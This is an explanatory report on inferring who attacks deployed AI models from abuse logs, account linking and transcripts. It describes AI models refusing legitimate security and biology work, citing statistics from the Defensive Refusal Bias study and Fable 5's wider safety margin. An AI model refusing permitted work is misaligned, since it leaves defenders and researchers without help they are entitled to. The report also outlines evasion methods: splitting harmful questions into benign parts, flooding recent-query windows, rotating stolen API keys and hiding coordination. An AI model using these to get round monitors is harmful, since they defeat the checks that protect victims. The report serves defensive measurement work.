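# Estimating who attacks deployed AI models from logged jailbreak attempts

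## What providers want to know about attackers, and what they can see

Providers, the companies that run AI models for outside users, keep records of attempts to misuse those models. Many of these attempts involve a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain help it should refuse. Estimating who attacks a deployed model means using these records to infer how many attackers there are, what they want, how skilled and well resourced they are, and how long they persist. These estimates help providers choose defences, because a measure that stops a bored teenager may do nothing against an intelligence service.

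A provider has flagged prompts and closed accounts, and neither converts easily into a number of people. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, reported banning 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024. For the next half-year Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000, and for the second half of 2025 Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million. The count fell by more than a third and then more than doubled, and a reader cannot tell whether the attackers changed or the company's detection did. The bans also cover any breach of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so an ordinary customer in an unsupported country counts the same as an extortionist.

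Published case studies have the opposite fault. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The investigators caution that these cases "aren't typical misuse", since they picked the most notable and novel ones.

### The quantity to estimate

An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts. The attacker population is every actor who tries to misuse a model in a stated period, caught or not. Give each actor a type x = (g, s, r, p), for goal, skill, resources and persistence. If N(x) is the number of actors of type x in the period, and N is the total over all types, then the target is N together with the shares

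π(x) = N(x) / N.

Statisticians call such a set of shares a joint distribution, because it gives the frequency of every combination of traits. Separate figures for each trait would be much less useful. Suppose that, of 1,000 actors, 100 are highly skilled and 100 want to break into companies. Those two figures would be the same whether none of the skilled actors wanted to break into companies or all 100 did.

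The definition needs to include a period because who attacks, and how they attack, changes over time. Such a change is called a distribution shift, and an average taken across one may not describe any single month correctly. The definition also needs to specify which platforms it covers. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model. If two providers each estimated their own attackers well and added the results together, they would still count some people twice.

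A provider also has to decide who counts as an attacker. Someone who gets a model to give a forbidden answer for fun has broken the rules but probably harmed nobody. Security testing is dual use, meaning it can serve lawful or harmful ends, and a hired tester may type much the same requests as an intruder.

### Prompts, accounts, actors and harm

Imagine that a provider could see everything about 100 actors over six months. The figures in this table are invented.

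| Type of actor | Flagged prompts | Accounts | Actors | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novices | 400 (4%) | 80 (20%) | 80 (80%) | $0.2 million (2%) |
| Scam crews | 1,500 (15%) | 300 (75%) | 15 (15%) | $1.8 million (18%) |
| Jailbreak enthusiasts | 8,000 (80%) | 12 (3%) | 4 (4%) | none |
| An espionage group | 100 (1%) | 8 (2%) | 1 (1%) | $8 million (80%) |

Expected harm is the chance that an actor succeeds multiplied by the damage if they do. The espionage group, for example, might have a one-in-ten chance of doing $80 million of damage. Four enthusiasts typed most of the prompts, scammers hold most of the accounts, and novices make up most of the actors, but four-fifths of the harm comes from a group that typed 1% of the flagged prompts. Strictly, the last column should include only uplift, the extra harm an actor can do because they have the model.

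The same pattern appears in real data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine spreads to others on the same network, made up 0.7% of the 13,873 actions in the data, but 54 accounts (6.5%) had used the model for it. Those accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. An analyst who ranked techniques by volume would have placed one of the best markers of a dangerous user near the bottom.

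Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, which is correct only if nobody in the sample ran more than one. OpenAI's investigators often use a larger unit. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, for example, treats each of two clusters of accounts as one campaign. Percentages from the two companies therefore can't be compared without some way of linking accounts to the people who run them.

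Even for one attacker, the numbers of sessions, policy violations and installations can differ. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who ran Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on a server he had broken into. The server's owner found his working directory and passed it to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions documenting breaches of at least 14 companies. Across these sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one. The Claude installation had previously belonged to a software developer, and the intruder kept other stolen installations in archived folders.

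If providers ranked attackers by number of flags, he would fall below an enthusiast who spent a busy evening trying jailbreaks. Counting by account could also mislead them, because some of his activity may have been logged under the names of the people he robbed. OpenAI saw little of his hacking and would have had reason to consider him a minor nuisance. However, the ten violations are those recorded in the files on the server, and the providers may have had other signals about him. The harm he did is also uncertain, because the researchers found no confirmation that he ever made money from the stolen data.

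### From a request to a log entry

An abuse log is the provider's record of conversations and accounts flagged, investigated or banned for misuse. Entries usually begin with a safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They dismiss it, send it up for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and may close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI also investigates a limited subset of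 cases in more depth when they show signs of serious real-world harm.

That OpenAI account is mainly about threats of violence, so the details of how OpenAI handles fraud or hacking may differ. For child sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, human experts review material only when a classifier flags it, so they don't see what the classifier misses.

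Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process in six steps: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share the findings. The company attributes activity only "where the evidence allows", so it bans some accounts without learning who ran them.

Some cases come to a provider's attention through outside tips. OpenAI's investigation of a scam network based in Cambodia, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), began with a lead from WhatsApp. Such tips favour operations that had already been noticed elsewhere. Other attempts end early. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now blocks prohibited cyber activity request by request on its most capable models. A user who gives up after one blocked request may never come to a reviewer's attention.

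An "entry" can therefore be a flag that nobody has read, a reviewed conversation, a ban or a full investigation. These differ greatly in reliability and number, so an analyst has to know which kinds a total includes.

### The kinds of record

Abuse logs cover real use at full scale, but outsiders see only what the provider chooses to publish. Four other kinds of record supplement them.

- Bounty reports come from bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, here jailbreaks. The hunters want the reward, and they explain their methods in order to get it.
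- Red-team transcripts record the work of a red team, people whom a provider engages to attack a system so that it can find the weaknesses. Their goals are assignments, so the transcripts are better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers want.
- Public jailbreak collections gather prompts that people have posted or shared. They preserve the wording and usually lose the user, along with any count of how often someone tried the prompt in earnest.
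- Recovered chat logs come from the computers on which attackers ran AI tools, whether their own machines or, as in the OALABS case, a server that the attacker had broken into.

Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, assembled a large set of this last kind. Its *Keep going bro you've got this* explains that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the computers where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers whose logs Talos collected had accidentally exposed them online. Such logs are unusually valuable because they include sessions that no classifier flagged and can span several providers. But they come from people careless enough to expose them, which introduces selection bias, the error that arises when some types of actor are more likely than others to enter a record.

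These categories of people overlap. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an intruder claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the intruder had also broken into and extorted. The bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but a jailbreak hunter could do the same.

### Ladders of attacker capability

Analysts commonly sort attackers into three levels: novices or lone actors, organised criminal groups, and state services. This ranking is convenient, but it confuses who an actor is with what the actor can do. Anthropic also found commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals among its cases, and neither clearly belongs to any of the three levels.

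RAND, an American research organisation, uses a finer scale that measures an operation by its people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale's five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, from a 2024 RAND report. Each level covers operations roughly comparable to, or less capable than, the one described in its row.

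| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups; also insiders |
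| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Existing infrastructure grows along with the budget, from none at OC1 to systems that a state has built over decades at OC5.

The scale needs care when applied to misuse, because RAND's researchers designed it for attacks on AI companies, such as model theft, and jailbreaking a public chatbot takes far fewer resources. The levels also describe operations, and one institution can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. A state agency that spends an afternoon on a jailbreak has made an OC1 effort,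 and its transcript may look like a hobbyist's.

AI makes a scale based on headcount less reliable. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker using stolen API keys (credentials that let software call a model, with usage billed to the key's owner), several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

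Work on misuse has nonetheless adopted the levels. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack scenarios, including ransomware at OC3. In each, risk depends on four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For one scenario, they asked nine security experts how much AI would raise each factor, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of actors, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed one while a count has no upper limit. Still, the number of actors is one of the factors on which expert judgement gives the least guidance, and a provider's records are directly relevant to it.

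### The chain of inference

The espionage group in the invented table has eight accounts. The provider catches two of them but does not connect them. A reviewer mistakes the activity on one for a lawful security test and dismisses it. The group that accounts for 80% of the expected harm then appears in the log as one account with about a dozen flagged prompts.

Avoiding that outcome takes a series of inferences, and each can fail separately:

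1. Someone has to connect prompts to accounts, and accounts to actors.
2. From the transcripts, an analyst infers each actor's goal, with dual-use requests as the hard case.
3. The analyst then judges the actor's skill and resources, setting aside what the model contributed.
4. The tally needs correcting for actors who never entered the log. This depends on the detection probability, the chance that an actor of a given type ends up there, which testers can measure with planted accounts that imitate that type.
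5. Bounty reports and red-team transcripts can fill some gaps, to the extent that hunters and testers resemble real attackers.
6. The estimate needs a date and an allowance for distribution shift, including shifts that the provider's own defences cause.
7. Privacy rules limit which records the provider may keep, count and share at every one of these stages.
8. The provider weighs the result, with its uncertainty, when it chooses defences.

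## From prompts and accounts to the people behind them

Providers ban accounts, so an analyst who wants to count attackers has to start with accounts. But one actor may run thousands of accounts, and many people may send requests through a single account, some without knowing they are using the model.

The largest published cases of one actor with many accounts involve illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's. Anthropic attributes these campaigns to Chinese AI companies with high confidence:

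| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 relayed in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days |

An analyst can't correct for this by assuming a typical volume per account. Zhipu put roughly 2,800 exchanges through each account and Moonshot about 56, both over ten days.

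Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies relied on the same proxy services. Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One of those customers, which Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Its requests reached Anthropic through Moonshot's proxy accounts, although the customer had never chosen to use Claude.

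A single account can also have a large organisation behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert influence operations. According to one of those reports, there were 300 operators in the user's province alone. OpenAI could not verify the figure, but if it is right, one entry in the abuse log represents hundreds of staff.

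Some members of an operation may not be attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign built around a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's recruits in Latin America apparently did their research in good faith.

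Since an actor can be a group, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which people belong to the same group, but not an exact headcount. Anthropic found several affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters working with their own tools and routines, and judged them to be parts of the same operation. Another analyst could reasonably count each affiliate separately. Either choice works if the analyst states it and applies it throughout.

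### Stolen keys

Stolen API keys cause a different error, because the account belongs to an innocent customer. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing power and hide behind its owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

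If the provider counts each such account as an attacker, it includes several innocent people and splits the real attacker's activity among them. Banning the accounts also punishes the victims. The analyst therefore has to separate the traffic within each account before linking any of it to other activity. A sudden change in network address, working hours, language or type of task can mark when a second person started using the account, although a company that has just hired a contractor may produce the same pattern.

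### Which signals investigators compare

To connect accounts, an investigator looks for things they have in common. Every signal has innocent explanations too.

| Signal | What counts as a match | Why strangers may match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Same card | A reseller pays for many customers |
| Network | Same address or proxy service | Thousands of people use one VPN |
| Device | Same browser and hardware details | People share computers |
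| Timing | Active in the same narrow windows | They live in the same time zone |
| Wording | Same rare phrases or instructions | Both copied a public prompt |
| Shared files | Same code or documents | Both downloaded a public tool |
| Targets | Same victims or topics | Two gangs chose the same victim |

A VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another location, makes the network signal especially weak. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one group that used VPNs to hide its location, and OpenAI's reports describe several more.

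Investigators can learn more by combining signals. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI grouped Korean-language accounts, many of which were active in the same narrow time windows. Each account seemed to have one job, such as configuring a server or converting a browser extension. Evidence from outside the platform can be stronger. In a separate case involving Chinese-language accounts, someone had reportedly also sent phishing messages from the email address used to register one ChatGPT account. Reused files help as well. Anthropic found influence operations that reused instruction documents almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people producing the content did not need to know one another, so the shared document may have been their only connection.

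Grouping users by location or language would have split one operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026. Its users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with more activity in Argentina and Kazakhstan, and they prompted in English or Russian. But they all produced Argentinian Spanish content defending the same man, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One user also asked ChatGPT to translate instructions that seemed to be for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

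The opposite danger appears in OpenAI's June 2026 report. Both account clusters it describes probably originated in China. Their users prompted in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs and attacked American policy, but OpenAI treated the clusters as separate. It also found that a social media account tied to one cluster had posted images previously shared by an older Chinese operation. The investigators called this overlap "insufficient" to establish a connection, which seems right because anyone can repost an image.

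Actors know about some of these signals. Operators in one of the June clusters wrote about keeping their Facebook accounts' activity separate so that the platform would not detect coordination.

### Scoring pairs and forming clusters

The threat reports describe signals and conclusions, without a formula for combining them. Statisticians have a standard approach to this kind of problem, called record linkage, which they use to decide whether two entries in different files refer to the same person. For each signal k, the analyst estimates two probabilities from accounts with known owners:

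- m is the chance that two accounts of the same actor match on the signal.
- u is the chance that two accounts of different actors match on it.

A match multiplies the odds that the pair belongs together by m/u, and a mismatch multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Thus

odds after the evidence = odds before × the product of these factors over all signals.

Suppose the odds that one actor runs two accounts start at 1 to 1,000 (all figures here are invented). Both accounts use the same VPN address, as do 40% of same-actor pairs and 2% of other pairs, which multiplies the odds by 20. They are also active at the same hours and in the same language, as are 80% of same-actor pairs and 10% of other pairs, which multiplies the odds by 8. They use different devices, which halves the odds. The odds are now 80 to 1,000, a probability of about 7%. If the accounts also share a payment card, as do 30% of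 same-actor pairs and one in 10,000 other pairs, the odds rise by a factor of 3,000 and the probability exceeds 99%.

The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, but they often aren't. Two strangers in Moscow may share a language, working hours and a popular VPN just because they both live in Moscow, yet the formula treats each match as separate evidence. The value of u also varies. Among customers of a reseller who pays for everyone with one card, nearly every pair matches on payment.

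The estimate of m is also likely to be too high for careful actors. The known cases mostly come from actors whom the provider managed to link, and these are likely to be the careless ones. Careful actors share fewer cards and devices between their accounts. The formula therefore gives each mismatch between those accounts too much weight as evidence of separate people, and a disciplined group is counted as several small, unrelated actors.

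The simplest way to form clusters from the scored pairs is to link every pair above a threshold and treat each connected group as one actor. If account A links to B, and B to C, all three are grouped together even if A and C share nothing. This helps keep an actor's accounts in one cluster when the actor gradually replaces cards and devices. However, one wrong link between two groups merges them entirely. An analyst can reduce that risk by requiring a new account to resemble most members of a cluster, or by having someone review any link that would join two large clusters.

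### A thousand banned accounts

Two kinds of error remain. A false merge puts different actors in one cluster, and a false split divides one actor among several clusters. In another invented example, 1,000 banned accounts really belong to 201 actors.

| True owners | Accounts | Actors | Strict rule finds | Loose rule finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy network | 400 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Scam crews with 15 accounts each | 300 | 20 | 60 | 11 |
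| Repeat offenders with 3 accounts each | 180 | 60 | 120 | 53 |
| People with one account | 120 | 120 | 120 | 115 |
| Total | 1,000 | 201 | 340 | 180 |

The strict rule links accounts only when they share a card or device. It makes no false merges, but it splits the network into 40 pieces, each crew into three, and each repeat offender into two.

The loose rule finds every true link and wrongly links one in 10,000 pairs of accounts belonging to different actors. The 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, of which 417,420 belong to different actors, so the rule creates about 42 wrong links. About 24 of these involve the network because it is so large. On average, they merge nine crews, seven repeat offenders and five people with one account into the network. The table counts only these mergers, and the other wrong links would reduce the total further.

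The loose rule's total is only 10% too low, but the rule makes the network appear to have about 561 accounts instead of 400, and almost half the crews disappear. Under the strict rule, people with one account fall from 60% of actors to 35%. False splits also make attackers look less persistent than they are. An operation that lasted for months, replacing accounts as it lost them, looks like dozens of attackers who each gave up within days.

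A rule that makes both false merges and false splits could return exactly 201 while getting most of the clusters wrong, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the linking worked. A better check is to have testers run several planted accounts as one actor and see whether the provider connects them. The analyst can also publish the strict and loose results as a range, which contains the true number if the strict rule makes no false merges and the loose rule makes no false splits.

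Linking accounts has to continue after a ban, because actors return. The Russian influence operation that OpenAI named "Stop News" returned with new accounts after being disrupted in 2024.

### When no single request looks harmful

The linking so far starts from accounts already flagged, but some harmful projects produce hardly any prompts worth flagging. For example, Anthropic found a dating-app fraud in which Claude played fake romantic partners, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception.

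*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who split a harmful task into many harmless-looking requests. Its Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses test whether a provider can catch this by recording each user's queries (the "state") and judging them together.

They first needed questions that were dangerous and difficult, since an attacker gains little from using a strong model for a task that a weak one can do. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics to make them more harmful. They kept only the questions that several strong models answered the same way, that safety-trained Claude models refused, and that weaker models without safeguards usually got wrong. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

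In the attack, a weak model split each biology question into parts, sent them to a strong model and combined the replies. Against GPT-5, this gave the right answer 50.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for asking directly and 18.7% for the best conventional jailbreak. The advantage was smaller against other models, and conventional jailbreaks did better against some less guarded ones.

Brown and colleagues then measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on individual jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

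The user-level test simulated people with between 10 and 400 past queries. The defence scored every query and passed up to 30 of the most suspicious to a model to assess together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. Keeping the most suspicious queries works better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker can send harmless queries to push harmful ones out of a recent window. False alarms still increased considerably when harmless queries greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

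This is good evidence that looking across conversations helps, but an AUC of 0.86 would not justify automatic bans. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users flags about 100 of them for every attacker it could catch. The simulated users' harmful and harmless queries also came from two labelled sets of exam questions, so they were much more neatly separated than real users' queries.

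The test also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one user. If it can't, it may miss the larger project. In OpenAI's Korean-language cluster, each account was used for one job, so a monitor that checked one account at a time would find a series of ordinary software tasks. The monitor has to examine the whole cluster, which makes it vulnerable to mistakes in linking accounts. Part of the project stays hidden if one person's accounts aren't all linked, and a stranger can come under suspicion if their account is linked by mistake.

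### Work that a provider never sees

Even a company that perfectly links an actor's activity on its own service misses what the actor does elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year came from the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail. Until then, anyone combining the two companies' cases would have counted that actor twice.

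Some actors use different models for different tasks. The dating-app operators used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies for human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. A company that saw only the picture requests would have had little reason to suspect fraud. In one of OpenAI's February 2026 cases, which began with a lead from Meta, a user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. The phishing group from the October report asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so.

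One provider's log shows only the minimum extent of these actors' activity, so it tends to understate their resources and persistence. The provider may also mistake a specialist's small request for an entire small project. Companies can fill some gaps by sharing indicators such as email addresses and domains within legal limits, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do.

Exchanging indicators helps much less with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log. According to the law-enforcement user's reports, teams in the province had tried locally run models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which indicated that the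 campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had edited the report elsewhere, OpenAI would have had a record only of the refused request, and the user would have appeared to have given up.

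## Telling a user's goal from a transcript

An analyst who has linked an actor's accounts can read the transcripts together for evidence of what the actor wanted. Most goals have an innocent counterpart that produces similar text.

| Goal | What the transcript may contain | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or fun | Many odd variations on one request | An attacker is trying out a jailbreak |
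| Getting past an unwanted refusal | The same ordinary request, reworded | The ordinary purpose is a cover story |
| Forbidden but minor content | Gore, sexual fiction, insults | The user plans to harass someone |
| Research | Systematic tests with recorded results | The user sells jailbreaks |
| Fraud | Scripts for befriending strangers | The user is building a companion app |
| Intrusion | Commands run against a company's network | The company hired a tester |
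| Influence work | Bulk posts in invented voices | The user works in marketing |
| Surveillance | Profiles of named people | The user is a journalist |
| Weapons | Pathogen research, military components | The user is a scientist or lawful supplier |
| Copying the model | Bulk requests for worked reasoning | A customer is evaluating the model |

Some actors have several goals. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into companies and ran a shop for stolen payment-card records. If the analyst counts that person under both intrusion and fraud, the shares add up to more than 100%. The analyst therefore needs a rule, such as recording only the main goal.

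*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) proposes a classifier with eight types of adversary, including "jailbreak", distillation and harmful use. A jailbreak is a method rather than a goal, so it does not belong on that list. A fraudster who jailbreaks a model fits both the jailbreak and harmful use types.

### Why people say they jailbreak

The best survey evidence on users' goals comes from Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 British adults, who closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. These users gave three reasons about equally often, and some gave more than one: testing the chatbot's boundaries (129 people), entertainment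 (121) and seeking specific information (120). One person said they had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

Only 351 people had ever had a request refused, and about two-thirds of them had tried to get around the refusal. A stricter model would therefore probably lead more people to attempt jailbreaks, even if their goals stayed the same.

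A provider can't determine from the survey how many jailbreakers are dangerous. "Seeking specific information" could cover a medical question or instructions for a crime, and few people would admit to seeking instructions for a crime. Even if all 231 jailbreakers surveyed had answered honestly and none had a criminal purpose, the share of all jailbreakers who do could be as high as 1.3% at the 95% confidence level.

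*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes interviews with 28 people who were publicly jailbreaking models in the winter of 2022–23. Most did it for fun. Others mentioned curiosity, worry about what the models might do, their careers or attention on social media. None admitted wanting to do harm. But the researchers recruited people who were active in open discussions, along with others those people suggested, and acknowledged that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Both studies support the assumption that most people who jailbreak models are harmless, but they can't be used to estimate the share who aren't.

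### Requests that attackers and defenders share

Many requests in security work could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, along with the four categories that the safety classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 use for cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
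| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

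These categories rank requests by the damage they could do, not by what the user intends. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. For high-risk dual use, it says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A request rarely contains reliable evidence of either. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, so a breakdown of goals based on their flags would include almost no scammers.

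The number of flags also depends on how cautious the provider is. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that security researchers soon found the model blocking benign tasks. Anthropic expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That may be a sensible policy for blocking requests, but anyone who compared flag counts from before and after the change would mistake the additional false alarms for new attackers.

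In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, yet the three models they tested refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different now. Still, a log of those 291 refusals would have looked like a record of attempted hacking, even though none of the prompts came from an attacker.

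A user's claim to be authorised can help an analyst decide which cases to examine first, but it does not prove the user's role (*Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, 2026). Attackers can make the same claim, though *Defensive Refusal Bias* shows the harm done by treating such claims as suspicious.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests by their technical content, including how often legitimate users would make them, rather than by their stated purpose. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for identical actions after a different introduction. How often legitimate users make a request affects how much it should change an analyst's estimate that the user is an attacker. Suppose one in 1,000 users who ask about security is an attacker,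 and attackers are 20 times as likely as others to make a certain request. The chance that someone who makes it is an attacker is still only about 2%.

### Five cases from biology

Intruders leave victims and stolen data, which help to establish what they wanted. A biologist's transcript usually has nothing comparable. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which its models assisted, or nearly assisted, work that could support biological weapons:

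1. A platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. One request concerned a grant application for research to enhance a mosquito-borne virus.
2. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
3. A customer of an account reseller had Claude draft a grant application, in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.
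4. A researcher in a state-supported programme catalogued animal venoms and built a system for designing related molecules, with new painkillers among the aims.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, largely for stated medical purposes.

All five projects could have produced useful medicine or science. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it concludes that nobody can reliably identify intent in such technical fields.

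Its investigators relied mostly on evidence other than the scientific questions. The first grant application looked civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The platform's developers disguised their users' locations and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The bird flu researcher used an auto-generated username and connected through American servers. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

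These clues differ in strength. Anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude, so doing so is weak evidence of a harmful goal. Sending refused requests elsewhere is suspicious, but a developer doing harmless work might do it because their customers were frustrated. The vague progress reports are harder to explain, although confidentiality rules could be the reason. The military institute is probably the most informative clue about the programme, but it reveals little about the individual scientist. Anthropic says that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. An analyst could judge such a researcher's intentions correctly and still be wrong about the organisation's goal.

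The classifiers blocked the first grant request and restricted the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. They did little to hinder the other three projects, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic also argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, because capable ones know that providers are watching. If so, unsophisticated attackers are overrepresented among the transcripts where the user's goal is most obvious.

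Working documents can be much better evidence of a user's goal. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user was procuring goods for Russian government and defence customers. The individual requests for quotes and supplier lists were ordinary, but the user's briefings to a director described the arrangement as a way to evade European trade controls.

### How a model assigns a goal

Reviewers could not read every transcript, so a provider would have a model sort most of them. The model receives a transcript and a set of definitions and returns either one label or a probability for each goal. *Inference-Layer Security* applies its classifier to a user's session, arguing that a single request is too noisy and that an account's entire history can hide when an attack began.

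People then have to check the labels, and they often disagree. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) used prompts selected because they were difficult for an earlier set of classifiers. Annotators read each prompt alone, wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and rated how harmful it was. The final collection has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, 225 of which had more than one annotator.

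The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Ferrao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.55 for labeling prompts as harmful or safe. If annotators called half the prompts harmful, they would have agreed on 77.5% of all prompts, compared with 50% by chance.

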